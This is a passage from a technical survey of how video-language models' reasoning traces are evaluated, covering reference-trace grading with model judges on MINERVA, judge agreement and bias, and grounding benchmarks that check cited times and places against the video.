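The most important measurement is the model's accuracy when it answers without reasoning first, compared with chance. Testers should read this answer from the option probabilities where they can, as Lin and colleagues do, and otherwise limit the reply to a single letter. To show that a question needs reasoning as well as sight, they need a score close to chance without reasoning and a much higher score with it. Both scores must come from the same weights and the same frames, and the result must hold for more than one family of models.

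Several other figures would make the comparison interpretable:

- the number of answers that reasoning corrected and the number it spoiled, for each type of question, with a repeat of the direct run to show how many results change anyway
- the tokens that the model actually wrote in each condition, and the number of responses that ended without an answer
- the effect of reasoning when the model gets no video
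- the effect of reasoning when the model gets an accurate written description in place of the video, at least for a sample of clips that people can transcribe.

For PAI-Bench-U, the paired count is the easiest of these to produce, because anyone who kept the model responses from which Zhou and colleagues calculated their averages could do it without running a model again.

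## Grading a reasoning trace against a human-written one

Comparing accuracy with and without reasoning shows whether writing out steps helps a model, but the steps may be wrong. A grader can check them against a reference trace, a human-written account of the steps that lead to the correct answer. For the question about the robot arm and the sponge, a reference might read: "The arm lifts the sponge at 0:04, moves it over the open drawer at 0:07 and lets go at 0:09. The sponge stays in the drawer until the clip ends, so the answer is yes." Anyone with this text can mark a model's trace without watching the clip.

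MINERVA has a reference trace for each of its 1,515 questions. Nagrani and colleagues had annotators with graduate degrees write the traces by hand and instructed them to include only the steps a person would need to reach the answer. The traces average 92 words and about four timestamps.

### The rubric and the judge

To build a rubric, the researchers read traces from several models and sorted the mistakes into four kinds.

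| Criterion | What the grader asks | A mistake of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual correctness | Did the model see, read and hear the relevant details correctly? | Reading a basketball score of 62–60 as 60–60 |
| Temporal localization | Does the trace give times for its evidence, and are they right? | Placing an announcement at 3:04 when it came at 2:15 |
| Logical reasoning | Does the conclusion follow from what the trace reports, accurate or not? | Deciding that a man in a cage is called Ryan because another character uses that name |
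| Completeness | Does the trace include every step it needs? | Giving the sum of the numbers on six game tiles without listing them |

A trace gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each of four criteria, because both people and models had trouble applying longer scales consistently. The total is the average of the four scores, each divided by two so that it falls between 0 and 1.

People can apply this rubric, but they are slow and expensive, so the researchers also used a model judge, a language model that scores another model's trace against instructions. Their method, called MiRA, uses Gemini 2.0 Pro. The judge's prompt contains the four criteria, four graded examples, the question with its options, the reference trace with the correct answer, and the trace to mark. The judge returns four numbers. It works only from text, which costs much less than processing a long video for every trace.

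### Eleven cars in the wrong scene

One MINERVA question requires counting the cars that drive past outside while a man in a navy sweater vest speaks for the first time. According to the reference, he speaks from 0:05 to 0:48, the road is visible through a glass balcony door, and 11 cars pass. A model correctly answered 11, but its trace has him starting to speak at about 7:15, followed by a plan to count the cars from then on and a total of 11.

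Nagrani and colleagues report that people and the judge both scored this trace low, but they don't give its marks. A grader applying the rubric might award:

- 0 for temporal localization, because the scene is seven minutes too late
- 1 for perception, because cars do pass outside and the number matches, although it cannot have come from the right scene
- 2 for logic, because finding the scene, counting the cars and reporting the count is a sound method
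- 1 for completeness, because the trace announces a count but never lists a car.

The trace earns 4 of 8 points, so averaging the criteria gives it 0.5, even though the model probably took the number from the answer options.

In another example, the task is to add up all the numbers printed on an electrical connector. The model could not read them, so it guessed the digits from what such connectors usually show and got a total of 8. It then chose 348.34, assuming that "other minor digits" made up the difference. This answer also gets full credit under final-answer accuracy.

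### How well the judge agrees with people

To validate the judge, the researchers took two model traces for each of 200 questions. People scored the 400 traces with the rubric, and the judge scored them twice, once with the reference traces and once without. The table gives the average scores and the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores, where 1 is perfect agreement on which traces are better and 0 is none.

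| Criterion | Average, people | Average, judge with reference | Average, judge without | Correlation with reference | Correlation without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal localization | 0.440 | 0.434 | 0.711 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Perceptual correctness | 0.625 | 0.484 | 0.684 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Completeness | 0.725 | 0.748 | 0.871 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.770 | 0.848 | 0.920 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

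The reference helps most with timestamps. Without it, the judge cannot detect that a time such as 7:15 is wrong, and it scores times far too highly when they merely look precise. The judge's average score almost equals the human average when the reference is provided.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for. With a reference, this share is 62% for temporal localization but only 3% for logic. The logic correlation is 0.17 with a reference and 0.21 without one, a difference that is probably noise, since the 95% range for the 0.17 figure is about 0.07 to 0.26 when the 400 traces are treated as independent.

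The human graders also had the reference traces and did not need to watch the videos, so the correlations measure how closely the judge's grades match those of a person reading the same reference. If the reference is wrong, the judge and the human graders will probably make the same mistake.

### Why logic is the hardest part to grade

The judge agrees with people least on logic, which is what most people mean when they talk about a model's reasoning. Nagrani and colleagues suggest that the reference is little use here, because a trace can differ completely from it and still be coherent. The judge has to follow an unfamiliar argument and decide whether each step supports the next, whereas marking a timestamp only involves comparing two numbers.

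The scores also bunch near the top, which lowers the correlation. Suppose 10 of 100 traces have faulty logic, and a judge flags 10 traces, only five of which are faulty. It agrees with people on 90 traces, yet the correlation is only 0.44. If 50 traces were faulty and the judge still agreed on 90, with its mistakes split evenly between missed faults and false flags, the correlation would be 0.80. Bunching may explain part of the low correlation, though 0.17 is well below even the 0.44 in the first example.

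The graded examples in the judge's prompt may make matters worse. One is a single sentence giving the correct answer, that an entire audience must close its eyes, and it gets 2 for logic. Another is a single sentence stating that a building has five hearts on it, when it has nine, and it gets 0. Neither contains any inference, and the rubric's definition of logic disregards whether the observations are accurate, so the two should get the same mark. The examples instead make the judge more likely to reward a correct answer. The effect can't be very large, since Qwen2.5-VL answers only 35% of MINERVA's questions correctly and still averages 0.80 for logic, but the examples would be easy to correct.

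Some mistakes are also hard to classify. The trace about the man in the cage quotes a line of dialogue with the name Ryan, while in the reference somebody shouts "Jacob". If the model misheard the name, it made an error of perception, and its conclusion still follows from what it heard. People may disagree about such cases too. Without a figure for how well two human graders agree on logic, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the judge.

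A better procedure would grade logic separately. The judge would see the trace's observations and conclusion, but not the reference or the correct answer, and decide only whether the conclusion follows from the observations. The correlations suggest that removing the reference would do little harm. Until somebody validates such a judge, humans need to grade the logic.

### Similar accuracy, different traces

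Nagrani and colleagues also ran the judge on whole sets of traces from eight models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later applied the same scoring to Gemini 2.5 Pro and to their own system in *Active Video Perception*. Their system uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan where to look in a video, collect evidence and check whether it has enough.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Total | Time | Completeness | Perception | Logic |
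|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.3 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.1 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 35.9 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Active Video Perception | 65.6 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

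Qwen2.5-VL and VideoLLaMA3 are less than a point apart on accuracy, but Qwen2.5-VL scores 0.57 on its reasoning traces and VideoLLaMA3 scores 0.39. An engineer trying to find out why a model gave an answer would learn much more from Qwen2.5-VL's traces.

The two models score almost the same on perception. Nearly nine-tenths of the gap between them comes from temporal localization and completeness, which depend heavily on how much a model writes, so the gap does not show that Qwen2.5-VL understands the videos better. A trace with accurate observations but no timestamps scores 0 for temporal localization. One of the graded examples in the judge's prompt, on passes in a hockey game, gets 0 there for this reason and full marks on everything else. It would be more informative to report the share of observations that have a timestamp and, separately, the share of those timestamps that are right.

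Active Video Perception's higher total also comes from time and completeness, since its perception score is only 0.02 higher. The system has to attach a start and end time to every piece of evidence it collects, so some of the improvement follows from its output format. It and Gemini 2.5 Pro both score 0.97 on logic, so that score can hardly distinguish newer systems.

### Objects that traces leave out

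*Minerva-Ego* (Nagrani, Uijlings and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark from Google DeepMind, brings reference traces closer to embodied reasoning with 1,160 questions about kitchen videos that people filmed from their own viewpoint. One question asks which object the person touches third after taking some oil and opening a drawer. The reference traces have numbered steps, average 122 words, and link most of the objects they mention to outlines of those objects in the video.

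These links make it possible to check traces against a list of relevant objects. Traces from the four models tested included only 20% to 50% of those objects, whether the count required the full description ("left half of an apple") or accepted just the main noun ("apple"). Perception was also the lowest of the four rubric scores, while logic and completeness were high.

A trace can omit an object and still be right, so the researchers also tested whether pointing out the relevant objects would improve accuracy. They circled and labelled these objects and favoured frames that showed them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 50.3%. Overlooked objects therefore seem to cause some of its errors, but most of the gap between the model and people, who score 91.8%, has other causes.

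The frames a model receives may be one cause of a low perception score. In the main comparison, most models got 64 frames per video, and the videos last 20 minutes on average, so the frames would be about 19 seconds apart. One question asks why a mat moved. The annotator, who had the whole video, saw the person pick it up at 0:48. GPT-5 cites frames at 0:50 and 0:55 in its trace, finds no frame in which anyone lifts the mat, and concludes that a vacuum cleaner moved it. It may not have received a frame of the person picking up the mat. The reference correctly marks GPT-5's claim as false, but a reader can't tell from a low perception score whether the model misread its input or never received the evidence.

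### Correct answers with matching traces

The highest MINERVA score among these systems comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VLX-VR*. Their model searches the video in several rounds and stores what it finds, and it answers 78.79% of the questions correctly. They report that 96.20% of the traces behind its correct answers are consistent with the reference traces. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions with both a right answer and a consistent trace:

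0.7879 × 0.9620 = 75.80%

This joint rate suits the purpose better than a separate average for traces because it gives no credit for the eleven cars. It also allows one firm comparison. ByteDance's Seed2.1 Pro scores 70.7% on answers alone, so its joint rate cannot exceed that, however good its traces are.

The 96.20% is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues don't state who or what judged consistency, or how close a match had to be. The figure's meaning depends on how often the judge passes a faulty trace. If it passes a share t of sound traces and a share f of faulty ones, and the true share of sound traces is p, then the share it reports is:

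o = tp + f(1 − p), so p = (o − f) / (t − f)

Suppose the judge passes every sound trace. If it also passes 60% of faulty ones, a reported pass rate of 96.2% means that about 90% of traces are sound. If it passes 80% of faulty ones, only 81% are sound, and the joint rate falls from 75.8% to about 64%. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning until the judge has been tested on traces that people have already marked as faulty.

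Another problem is that VLX-VR was trained partly to agree with reference traces, which is also what the test measures. Li and colleagues do not identify the source of those training references, so it is unclear whether any came from MINERVA. They acknowledge that a trace may agree with a reference without showing how the model reached its answer.

The 78.79% accuracy figure doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 1,515 questions, since 1,193 correct would be 78.75% and 1,194 would be 78.81%. The evaluation may have used a slightly different set of questions or averaged several runs.

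### Counting steps and multiplying scores

Instead of marking a whole trace from 0 to 2, a grader can split both traces into steps and count how many match:

recall = reference steps that the trace contains / all reference steps

precision = correct and relevant steps in the trace / all steps in the trace

A grader needs to measure both recall, which falls when a model leaves something out, and precision, which falls when it adds errors or padding. The object count in *Minerva-Ego* measures only recall, so a trace that listed 30 kitchen objects, including all three relevant ones, would score 100% despite a precision of 10%. MINERVA's rubric has a similar gap, since its completeness criterion penalises missing steps but no criterion penalises irrelevant ones. The usual way to combine precision and recall is F1, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when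 both are high.

Scores based on matching steps depend on the grader's judgment of what counts as a match. The reference about the cars has three steps (when the man speaks, where the road is visible and how many cars pass), and so does the model's trace. Only the view of the road clearly matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 33%. If the grader also accepts the model's count of 11 cars, which equals the reference count but comes from the wrong scene, all three rise to 67%.

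Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *PsycheMME*, combine the trace and the answer in one score. Their 1,000 questions concern social situations on video, such as whether somebody wants help and when to offer it. Instead of full reference traces, the benchmark has notes on the visible and spoken cues that support each answer. AI agents proposed the questions, answers and cues, and five researchers with psychology backgrounds reviewed every question and had to approve it unanimously. The score for a question is:

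s = a × c × e × ℓ / 1.44

Here a is the credit for the answer, from 0 to 1, and c is 1 if the model gives any informative explanation and 0 if it doesn't. The support from the annotated cues, e, and the coherence of the logic, ℓ, are each scored 1.2 for top marks, 1.0 for adequate, 0.8 for weak, 0.5 for a contradiction and 0 for an explanation that can't be evaluated. Dividing by 1.44, which is 1.2 squared, caps the score at 100%.

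A wrong answer scores zero, however good the reasoning. A right answer with adequate support and logic scores 1/1.44, or 69%. If the cues contradict the explanation but its logic is fully coherent, the score is 0.5 × 1.2 / 1.44, or 42%. The table applies these rules to the trace about the cars.

| Scoring rule | Credit |
|---|---|
| Final-answer accuracy | 100% |
| Step matching (F1) | 33% or 67% |
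| Average of MINERVA's four criteria | 50% |
| PsycheMME's product | 42% |
| Right answer and consistent trace | 0% |

Explanations that are only adequate lose 31% of their credit in PsycheMME's combined score, so the drop from accuracy to that score does not measure how many explanations are wrong. The judge's labels behind the score are more useful. Across 17 models, the judge found weak or contradicted support in 49.7% of correct answers about when to respond to someone (283 of 569), compared with 7.6% of other correct single-choice answers. The models often chose the right moment but justified it with the wrong evidence, as with the car count. A benchmark could publish the percentage of correct answers with weak or contradicted support for each type of question without choosing any weights.

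### More than one valid route

A reference trace records one way to reach an answer, and a model may find another. Nagrani and colleagues argue that sound traces can vary less for videos than for mathematics, because they all have to find the right moments and describe them correctly. This argument works well for the car question, where every sound trace has to draw on the same 43 seconds of video.

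Grading against a human-written trace is less convincing for a question about the average value of the green player's territories in a filmed game of Risk, a board game in which players place troops on territories. In the reference, the annotator finds the ten green territories on the map, adds up their numbers to get 27, and divides by ten. VLX-VR read the 10 and the 27 from the player's panel on the screen and did the same division. Its method is shorter and probably less prone to error, but under a strict step count, most of the reference steps would be counted as missing.

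The reference can also be debatable. In the dough question, the woman starts mixing with a spoon at 1:11, starts kneading by hand at 1:21 and stops at 2:40. The annotator counts from 1:11 and gets 89 seconds, but someone who counts only kneading by hand would get 79. Half of each is 44.5 and 39.5 seconds, and the closest option to both is 45. A judge that compares times with the reference would mark down a trace that gives 79 seconds, although its reading of the question is arguably better.

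Sometimes the human-written reference has less detail than the trace it is used to grade. For a question about how many women sit in the front row of an audience, the annotator reports only that they counted five. VLX-VR found four women, two men and one person whose face was out of frame, and answered four. Its answer is marked wrong, but its trace shows that the uncertainty is about the person whose face was out of frame.

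Annotators could reduce these problems by listing the evidence that any valid solution needs, with a tolerance for each timestamp, instead of recording one person's reasoning. A second annotator could solve the question independently, and the reference could include both solutions. Judges also need a way to mark a trace as valid but different, so that a person can check it. These changes would matter for robots because there is often more than one sensible reason for choosing the next action.

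### Bias in the judge

Critics suspect that model judges reward fluent writing. In the MINERVA results, the judge scored traces higher than people did on all four criteria when it had no reference, which fits this suspicion. With a reference, it was slightly stricter than people on time and much stricter on perception, but still more generous on logic. However, a judge can be lenient for reasons other than style. A direct test would compare the judge's scores for plain and polished versions of the same trace, with every claim and timestamp unchanged. It would also include polished traces with a deliberate error, to measure how often the judge misses mistakes in well-written traces.

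A judge might also favour models from its own family. In *Minerva-Ego*, the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini models did best on all four criteria. The four models kept the same order when GPT-5 repeated the grading. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it is evidence against family bias having put the Gemini models first. Family bias could still have affected the size of their lead, and both judges could share some other bias, such as a preference for longer traces.

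*PsycheMME* allows another check, because its judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the models tested. After the explanations were graded, Qwen3.8-27B kept 91% of the credit it had earned for its answers, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 93% for both Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The judge did not rate its own explanations above those of the strongest competitors, though it could still have rated its own too highly.

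Hu and colleagues also asked five psychology experts to review 300 of the judge's decisions, and the experts endorsed them in 1,352 of 1,500 assessments, or 90.1%. This figure isn't directly comparable with MINERVA's correlations, because the experts reviewed decisions the judge had already made, while MINERVA's graders scored the traces with the rubric themselves. People often accept a reasonable suggestion that they would not have made themselves. A high endorsement rate is also easier to reach when most explanations are good, as in the example of the judge that agreed on 90 of 100 traces but missed half the faulty ones.

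An earlier section described a judge that agreed with people on 97% of maths traces. Unlike a maths trace, a description of a video does not contain all the evidence needed to check it. A judge that is reliable on one kind of trace may therefore be unreliable on another, so each benchmark has to validate its own judge.

### Writing to the rubric

Telling a model how its traces will be graded can also raise their score. On MINERVA, Gemini 2.0 Flash's traces scored 0.65 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, and 0.75 when the prompt also included the grading criteria. Under those criteria, a trace should give time ranges and include every step, so the model may simply have written more time ranges and steps.

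The model may also have reasoned better, because adding the criteria to the prompt raised its accuracy. But it answered only 34 more questions correctly, a gain that exceeds the margin of error only if the new prompt changed the result on fewer than about a fifth of the questions. The trace score rose by 15% of its earlier value and accuracy by about 4%, so much of the improvement in the traces did not lead to better answers.

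Including the criteria in the prompt is fair if every tester does it, and Nagrani and colleagues say they based the prompts for all the models they tested on their best one. Comparing scores from different publications, as in the table with Active Video Perception, can be unfair because the prompts may differ. Testers should publish the prompt and report scores with and without the criteria. They could also leave some checks out of the prompt, such as whether the trace contains claims that the reference contradicts.

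### A trial on PAI-Bench-U

A sample of 200 reference traces, rather than all 1,214, would be enough to test whether this kind of grading works on PAI-Bench-U. MINERVA's validation used 200 questions with two traces for each. At MINERVA's average length, 200 references would total about 18,000 words. Two people could independently grade the 400 traces to measure how well they agree with each other before anyone compares their grades with a judge's.

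Grading 200 traces from one model would estimate the share with a serious error to within about seven percentage points. The sample should include many traces with correct answers from BridgeData V2 and RoboFail, where lucky guesses are probably most common. It should also include some traces with errors researchers added on purpose, such as a sponge that lands on the counter instead of in the drawer, because the judge's pass rate on those traces is f in the formula above.

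## Checking a reasoning trace against the video

A record of the video holds only facts, such as that the gripper opens over the drawer at 0:09, so it does not favour one route to the answer as a human-written reference trace does. If a model states its evidence in a fixed format, a program can compare each claim with the record. Researchers use the term "grounding" for the agreement between a trace's claims and what the video shows, including when and where events occur.

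### The event, its time and its place

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *V-STaR*, ask what, when and where about 2,094 videos. In a sitcom clip, the "what" question is what Leonard looks at while he talks to his friends (his laptop). The "when" question asks for the seconds during which he looks at it, and the "where" question asks for boxes around the laptop. A language model marks the first answer, but the other two need only arithmetic, a ratio called intersection over union:

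temporal overlap = seconds in both spans / seconds in either span

spatial overlap = area in both boxes / area in either box

A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. Suppose the robot moves the sponge from 0:04 to 0:09 in the record, and the model's answer is 0:06 to 0:12. The spans share three seconds and together cover eight, so the score is 3/8, or 0.375. If the clip is 12 seconds long, answering "the whole clip" would score higher, at 5/12, or 0.42.

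Box scores can also mislead. In one V-STaR example, the reference box around a man with a bat measures 262 by 345 pixels. One model's box measures 80 by 160 pixels and lies entirely inside the reference box, but it scores only 0.14, the ratio of the two areas (12,800/90,390).

GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the "what" questions correctly. On 15.1% of all questions, it answered correctly and gave a time span with an overlap of at least 0.3. On 4.5%, it met both conditions and its boxes also had an overlap of at least 0.1. So only about one in 13 of its correct answers came with a roughly correct time and place.

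Localization scores, like accuracy, should be compared with a chance level. The annotated moments fill 19.3% of their videos on average, so a baseline that always selects the whole video would average an overlap of about 0.19. GPT-4o averaged 0.17, and 13 of the 16 models scored below this baseline. The annotated objects cover about 20% of the frame, and only Sa2VA, a model built to outline objects, scored higher than a box around the entire frame would.

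V-STaR also gives the model the correct answer to each earlier question, so that one mistake does not affect later answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's boxes had an average overlap of 13.6% when it was given the time span and 2.0% when it was not. Cheng and colleagues see this as a gap between implicit knowledge and explicit reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the time span narrows down the frames the model has to search. Because the model is given the earlier answers, V-STaR tests whether it can find the evidence once it knows the answer, not whether it found the evidence before answering.

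### Physical events in damaged video

*Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (Osmanli, Cheng and Gong, 2026) requires the model to give all three parts in a single response. Its benchmark, from April 2026, has 1,560 clips: 600 of people handling objects (SSV2), 600 of cooking (YouCook2), 275 from HoloAssist (also a source of clips for PAI-Bench-U), and 85 of traffic at roundabouts. The clips cover gravity, fluids, collisions, deformation, friction and changes of state.

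They tested ten models on the original clips and on three damaged versions: one with its frames in random order, one blurred and grey, and one with half its frames blacked out. The table gives the scores on the original clips, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the change in a combined score after each kind of damage.

| Model | Naming | Time overlap | Place overlap | Shuffled | Blurred | Half blacked out |
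|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.687 | 0.183 | 0.056 | +3% | +23% | +34% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 0.635 | 0.126 | 0.051 | +8% | +30% | +13% |
| Molmo2 | 0.548 | 0.322 | 0.023 | +13% | +9% | −3% |
| Gemma4 | 0.481 | 0.455 | 0.034 | +8% | +5% | −14% |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.393 | 0.263 | 0.036 | +36% | +6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.378 | 0.560 | 0.073 | +3% | +7% | +9% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.319 | 0.547 | 0.042 | −2% | −7% | +3% |
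| Qwen3.5 | 0.310 | 0.323 | 0.037 | +40% | +9% | −4% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.232 | 0.373 | 0.033 | −4% | −5% | −29% |
| InternVideo2.5 | 0.189 | 0.285 | 0.027 | +24% | +6% | −30% |

The two models that were best at naming events were the worst at timing them, and no model was good at locating them in the frame. The low location scores may partly reflect errors in the reference boxes, which software drew. The researchers checked only about 120 records by hand, and they found first-person and traffic clips ambiguous even for people. Testing people on the same clips would show how much of the shortfall is due to the models.

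More surprisingly, shuffling raised the combined score for eight of the ten models, and so did blurring. Osmanli and colleagues found the gains mostly in clips where the model had originally done badly. Chance would produce some of that pattern, because a clip with an unluckily low score tends to do better on a second attempt, but chance does not explain why the averages rose.

The combined score may be part of the explanation. It comes from V-STaR and averages −ln(1 − x + ε) over the three parts, where x is the score for a part and ε is a tiny constant. One strong part can produce a high score, although Osmanli and colleagues describe the score as high only when all three parts are strong. A model with 0.9 for naming and 0 for time and place gets 0.77, while a model with 0.5 for each gets 0.69. Parts with near-perfect scores raise the average far more. Applying the formula to VideoLLaMA3's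 three average scores would give 0.41, but its published combined score, averaged over clips, is 2.634. Many clips must therefore have one part at or near 1, perhaps because the event filled the clip and the model answered with the whole clip.

Earlier audits shuffled frames to test whether questions depended on their order. Here, shuffling also makes the answer key wrong, because it scatters the event's frames through the clip while the time span in the key stays the same. Unless the event fills the clip, a model can match that span only by chance or because it tends to predict similar spans. Researchers should therefore report the three parts separately for damaged clips.

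The average combined score also depended on how the question was worded. It was 1.779 when the question emphasised the physics, 1.139 when it followed the style of V-STaR and 0.547 when it used a neutral template. Qwen3-VL fell from second place with the physics wording to last with the V-STaR wording (2.551 to 0.116). The correct times and places were the same in all three versions, but the expected descriptions were shorter in the V-STaR and neutral versions, so the drop may partly reflect how the model phrases its answers.

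### Evidence spread over several moments

Many answers depend on more than one event, and scoring rules differ in which mistakes they penalize. *ASSEMBLE* (2026) counts a response as grounded if the answer is correct and its citations have a precision of at least 0.5 against the annotated evidence. A trace with a correct answer can therefore pass while citing only one of four necessary moments. *CaST-Bench* (2026), a set of 2,066 questions about causes, averages temporal overlap over every annotated piece of evidence, which penalizes a model for omitting evidence but not for adding irrelevant moments.

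*EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an F1 score, which penalises both mistakes. A cited moment counts only if its time span and description both match an annotated one. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 10.6 out of 100, but people scored only 56.3, so the rule probably rejects a lot of reasonable evidence. It is therefore fairer to compare the model with people than with a perfect score. GPT-5.6 Luna reached 57% of the human score for strictly correct answers and 19% for evidence.

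*V-STORM* (Jiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) requires models to cite times and object locations at each reasoning step, and scores the answer, the reasoning and the grounding separately. It reports that models can often find the relevant evidence but fail to combine it over several steps.

### Whether the model received the evidence

A trace may cite a moment that falls between the frames the model received. *TRACE* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) checks this with VES-Bench, which has 600 four-option questions on 348 videos averaging about seven minutes. Half the questions are about the order of several events, and half are about how often something happens.

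Each question comes with a set of time intervals, 3.4 on average, that are all needed to answer it. Removing any one of them leaves at least two options possible. The testing program logs which frames the model received, and an answer counts as supported if it is correct and at least two of those frames fall inside every interval:

supported accuracy = correct answers with every interval covered / all questions

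| System | Frames per question | Accuracy (%) | Supported accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 35.3 | 2.5 | 32.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 42.7 | 6.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64 | 43.8 | 15.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 128 | 57.5 | 40.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 256 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 3.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 64 | 27.2 | 8.3 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64 | 43.7 | 14.3 | 29.4 |
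| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64 | 44.3 | 15.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 64 | 47.5 | 14.7 | 32.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 48.7 | 15.7 | 33.0 |
| VCA | 34.6 | 37.8 | 3.3 | 34.5 |
| Active Video Perception | 101.3 | 59.0 | 39.7 | 19.3 |
| TRACE | 98.7 | 63.5 | 50.7 | 12.8 |

The last three systems in the table use Gemini 3 Flash to choose which parts of the video to examine, while the rest receive evenly spaced frames. One of the three, the researchers' own TRACE, adds clips in rounds and stops when further clips no longer change the answer.

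Going from 128 to 256 frames barely changes Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy but raises its supported accuracy by 13 points. Accuracy alone would not show the benefit of the extra frames.

With evenly spaced frames, however, coverage depends on the sampling and the video, not on the model. All six models tested at 64 frames received the same frames, which covered every interval on 34.3% of questions. That figure was 35.4% among the questions Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly, so the model was hardly more likely to be right when it had the evidence. Combining the two kinds of question may hide a real benefit, because the counting questions had lower accuracy but a much larger share of supported answers. Even so, the gap between the two accuracy columns is a poor measure of how many answers were guesses.

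A second test by Liu and colleagues gives better evidence. They took the 304 questions that TRACE answered correctly with full coverage and replaced the frames from one necessary interval with nearby frames. The answer changed in 78.0% of cases, compared with 6.9% when they masked an unrelated stretch containing the same number of frames, so most of these answers depended on the annotated evidence. The other 22% may have depended on it too, since a model left with two possible options could still guess right.

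VES-Bench checks the model's input, not its reasoning trace. It can show that a model had no basis for a claim about a particular moment, but not whether a model that received all the necessary frames described them correctly.

### Video with a known list of events

Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Frequency Trap*, avoid annotation by generating the videos. The schedule of events used to render each clip is also its answer key. Their 2,190 clips from August 2026 show a ball hitting walls, an object blinking or a display changing state. Each clip lasts 24 seconds and has up to 12 events, at rates from 0.5 to 4 per second. The model must list every event with its time and then give the total.

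A listed time matches a true event if the two are no further apart than half the gap between events, and each event can match only once. If there are N true events, M listed events and K matches, the model missed N − K events and invented M − K. Precision is K/M and recall is K/N. Suppose the ball hits a wall at 5, 6, 7 and 8 seconds, which allows an error of half a second:

| Times listed (seconds) | Total given | Missed | Invented | F1 | What went wrong |
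|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2, 6.1, 9.4, 10.3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | Two mistakes cancel out |
| 5.1, 6.0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | The model missed events |
| 5.1, 6.0, 7.2, 8.1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | The model miscounted its own list |

Final-answer accuracy gives credit only to the first response, although the third has the best evidence.

Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the correct total for 21.1% of the clips. Its event lists matched 3,907 of the 12,240 true events and included 2,096 events that did not occur. Of the matches, 1,556 had a wrong detail, such as the wrong wall. For 5.7% of clips with events, the total was correct but the event list had an F1 below 0.80, so roughly a quarter of the correct totals lacked good support.

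In easier clips, with at most three events at no more than two per second, the model listed 19% more events than occurred. In harder clips, with at least five events at 2.5 or more per second, it listed only 28% as many as occurred, and 71% of those it listed matched events in the video.

The second result may reflect frame rate more than reasoning. Gemini received about one frame per second, so a model that listed one event per frame would report between 25% and 40% of the events at those speeds. The 71% precision is also less impressive than it looks, because the matching windows of neighbouring events touch and almost any time within the sequence matches an event.

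Baskar and colleagues classify a wrong total as a counting failure if the model's list of events has an F1 of at least 0.80. This category is too broad. If a clip has 12 events and a model lists eight of them correctly and answers "eight", its list has an F1 of 0.80. The model missed four events but counted its list correctly. Comparing the total with M, the number of events listed, would separate missed events from miscounting. The distinction matters little for Gemini, since the category covers only 2.3% of its clips, but the category covers 29.7% of clips for GPT-5.6 Sol at one frame per second.

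The researchers also gave Gemini more frames of the bouncing ball. At four frames per second, the share of correct totals rose from 19.6% to 29.3%, but the average F1 of the lists fell from 36.6% to 3.7%. With three frames around every bounce, 68.6% of the totals were correct, but F1 was only 9.7%. They conclude that extra frames can improve the count without improving the list of events.

That is possible, especially since the groups of three reveal the number of bounces. But a model that receives separate images instead of a video may have no information about when each one was taken. The scoring program recognises only explicit timestamps, and it gave three InternVL3.5 models an F1 of zero even though 15% to 18% of their totals were correct. Printing the time on each frame would show whether the models failed to track the events or only their timing.

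### What a match with the record is worth

Checking claims against a record works best for catching invented evidence. In the MINERVA trace about passing cars, the cited scene does not overlap with the true one, so a program could reject the claim without a judge, however polished the writing. Descriptions are harder to check because someone still has to decide whether "his laptop" and "a computer" mean the same thing.

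Making the records by hand is slow. Annotating VES-Bench took about 470 hours, or 47 minutes for each question that survived the checks. Rendered video provides the record automatically, but a ball bouncing at a steady rate has little of the clutter and occlusion of a kitchen. Baskar and colleagues also tested 151 real exercise clips and again found that models were accurate mainly at low counts. They could not score the lists of events, because those clips have no schedule to compare them with. Robot simulators can also log every contact and object position, in scenes much closer to those in the embodied questions.

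Even an exact match does not show that the cited moment determined the answer. A model may identify the sponge in the drawer from the last frame and only afterwards add, correctly, that the gripper opened at 0:09. Video-R2 addresses this problem by scoring how much internal attention the model gives to the video during reasoning. The masking test on VES-Bench is more direct, but it shows only that the answer depended on the frames, and a model can depend on frames that its trace never mentions.

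## Whether the trace supports the answer given, and what training does to both

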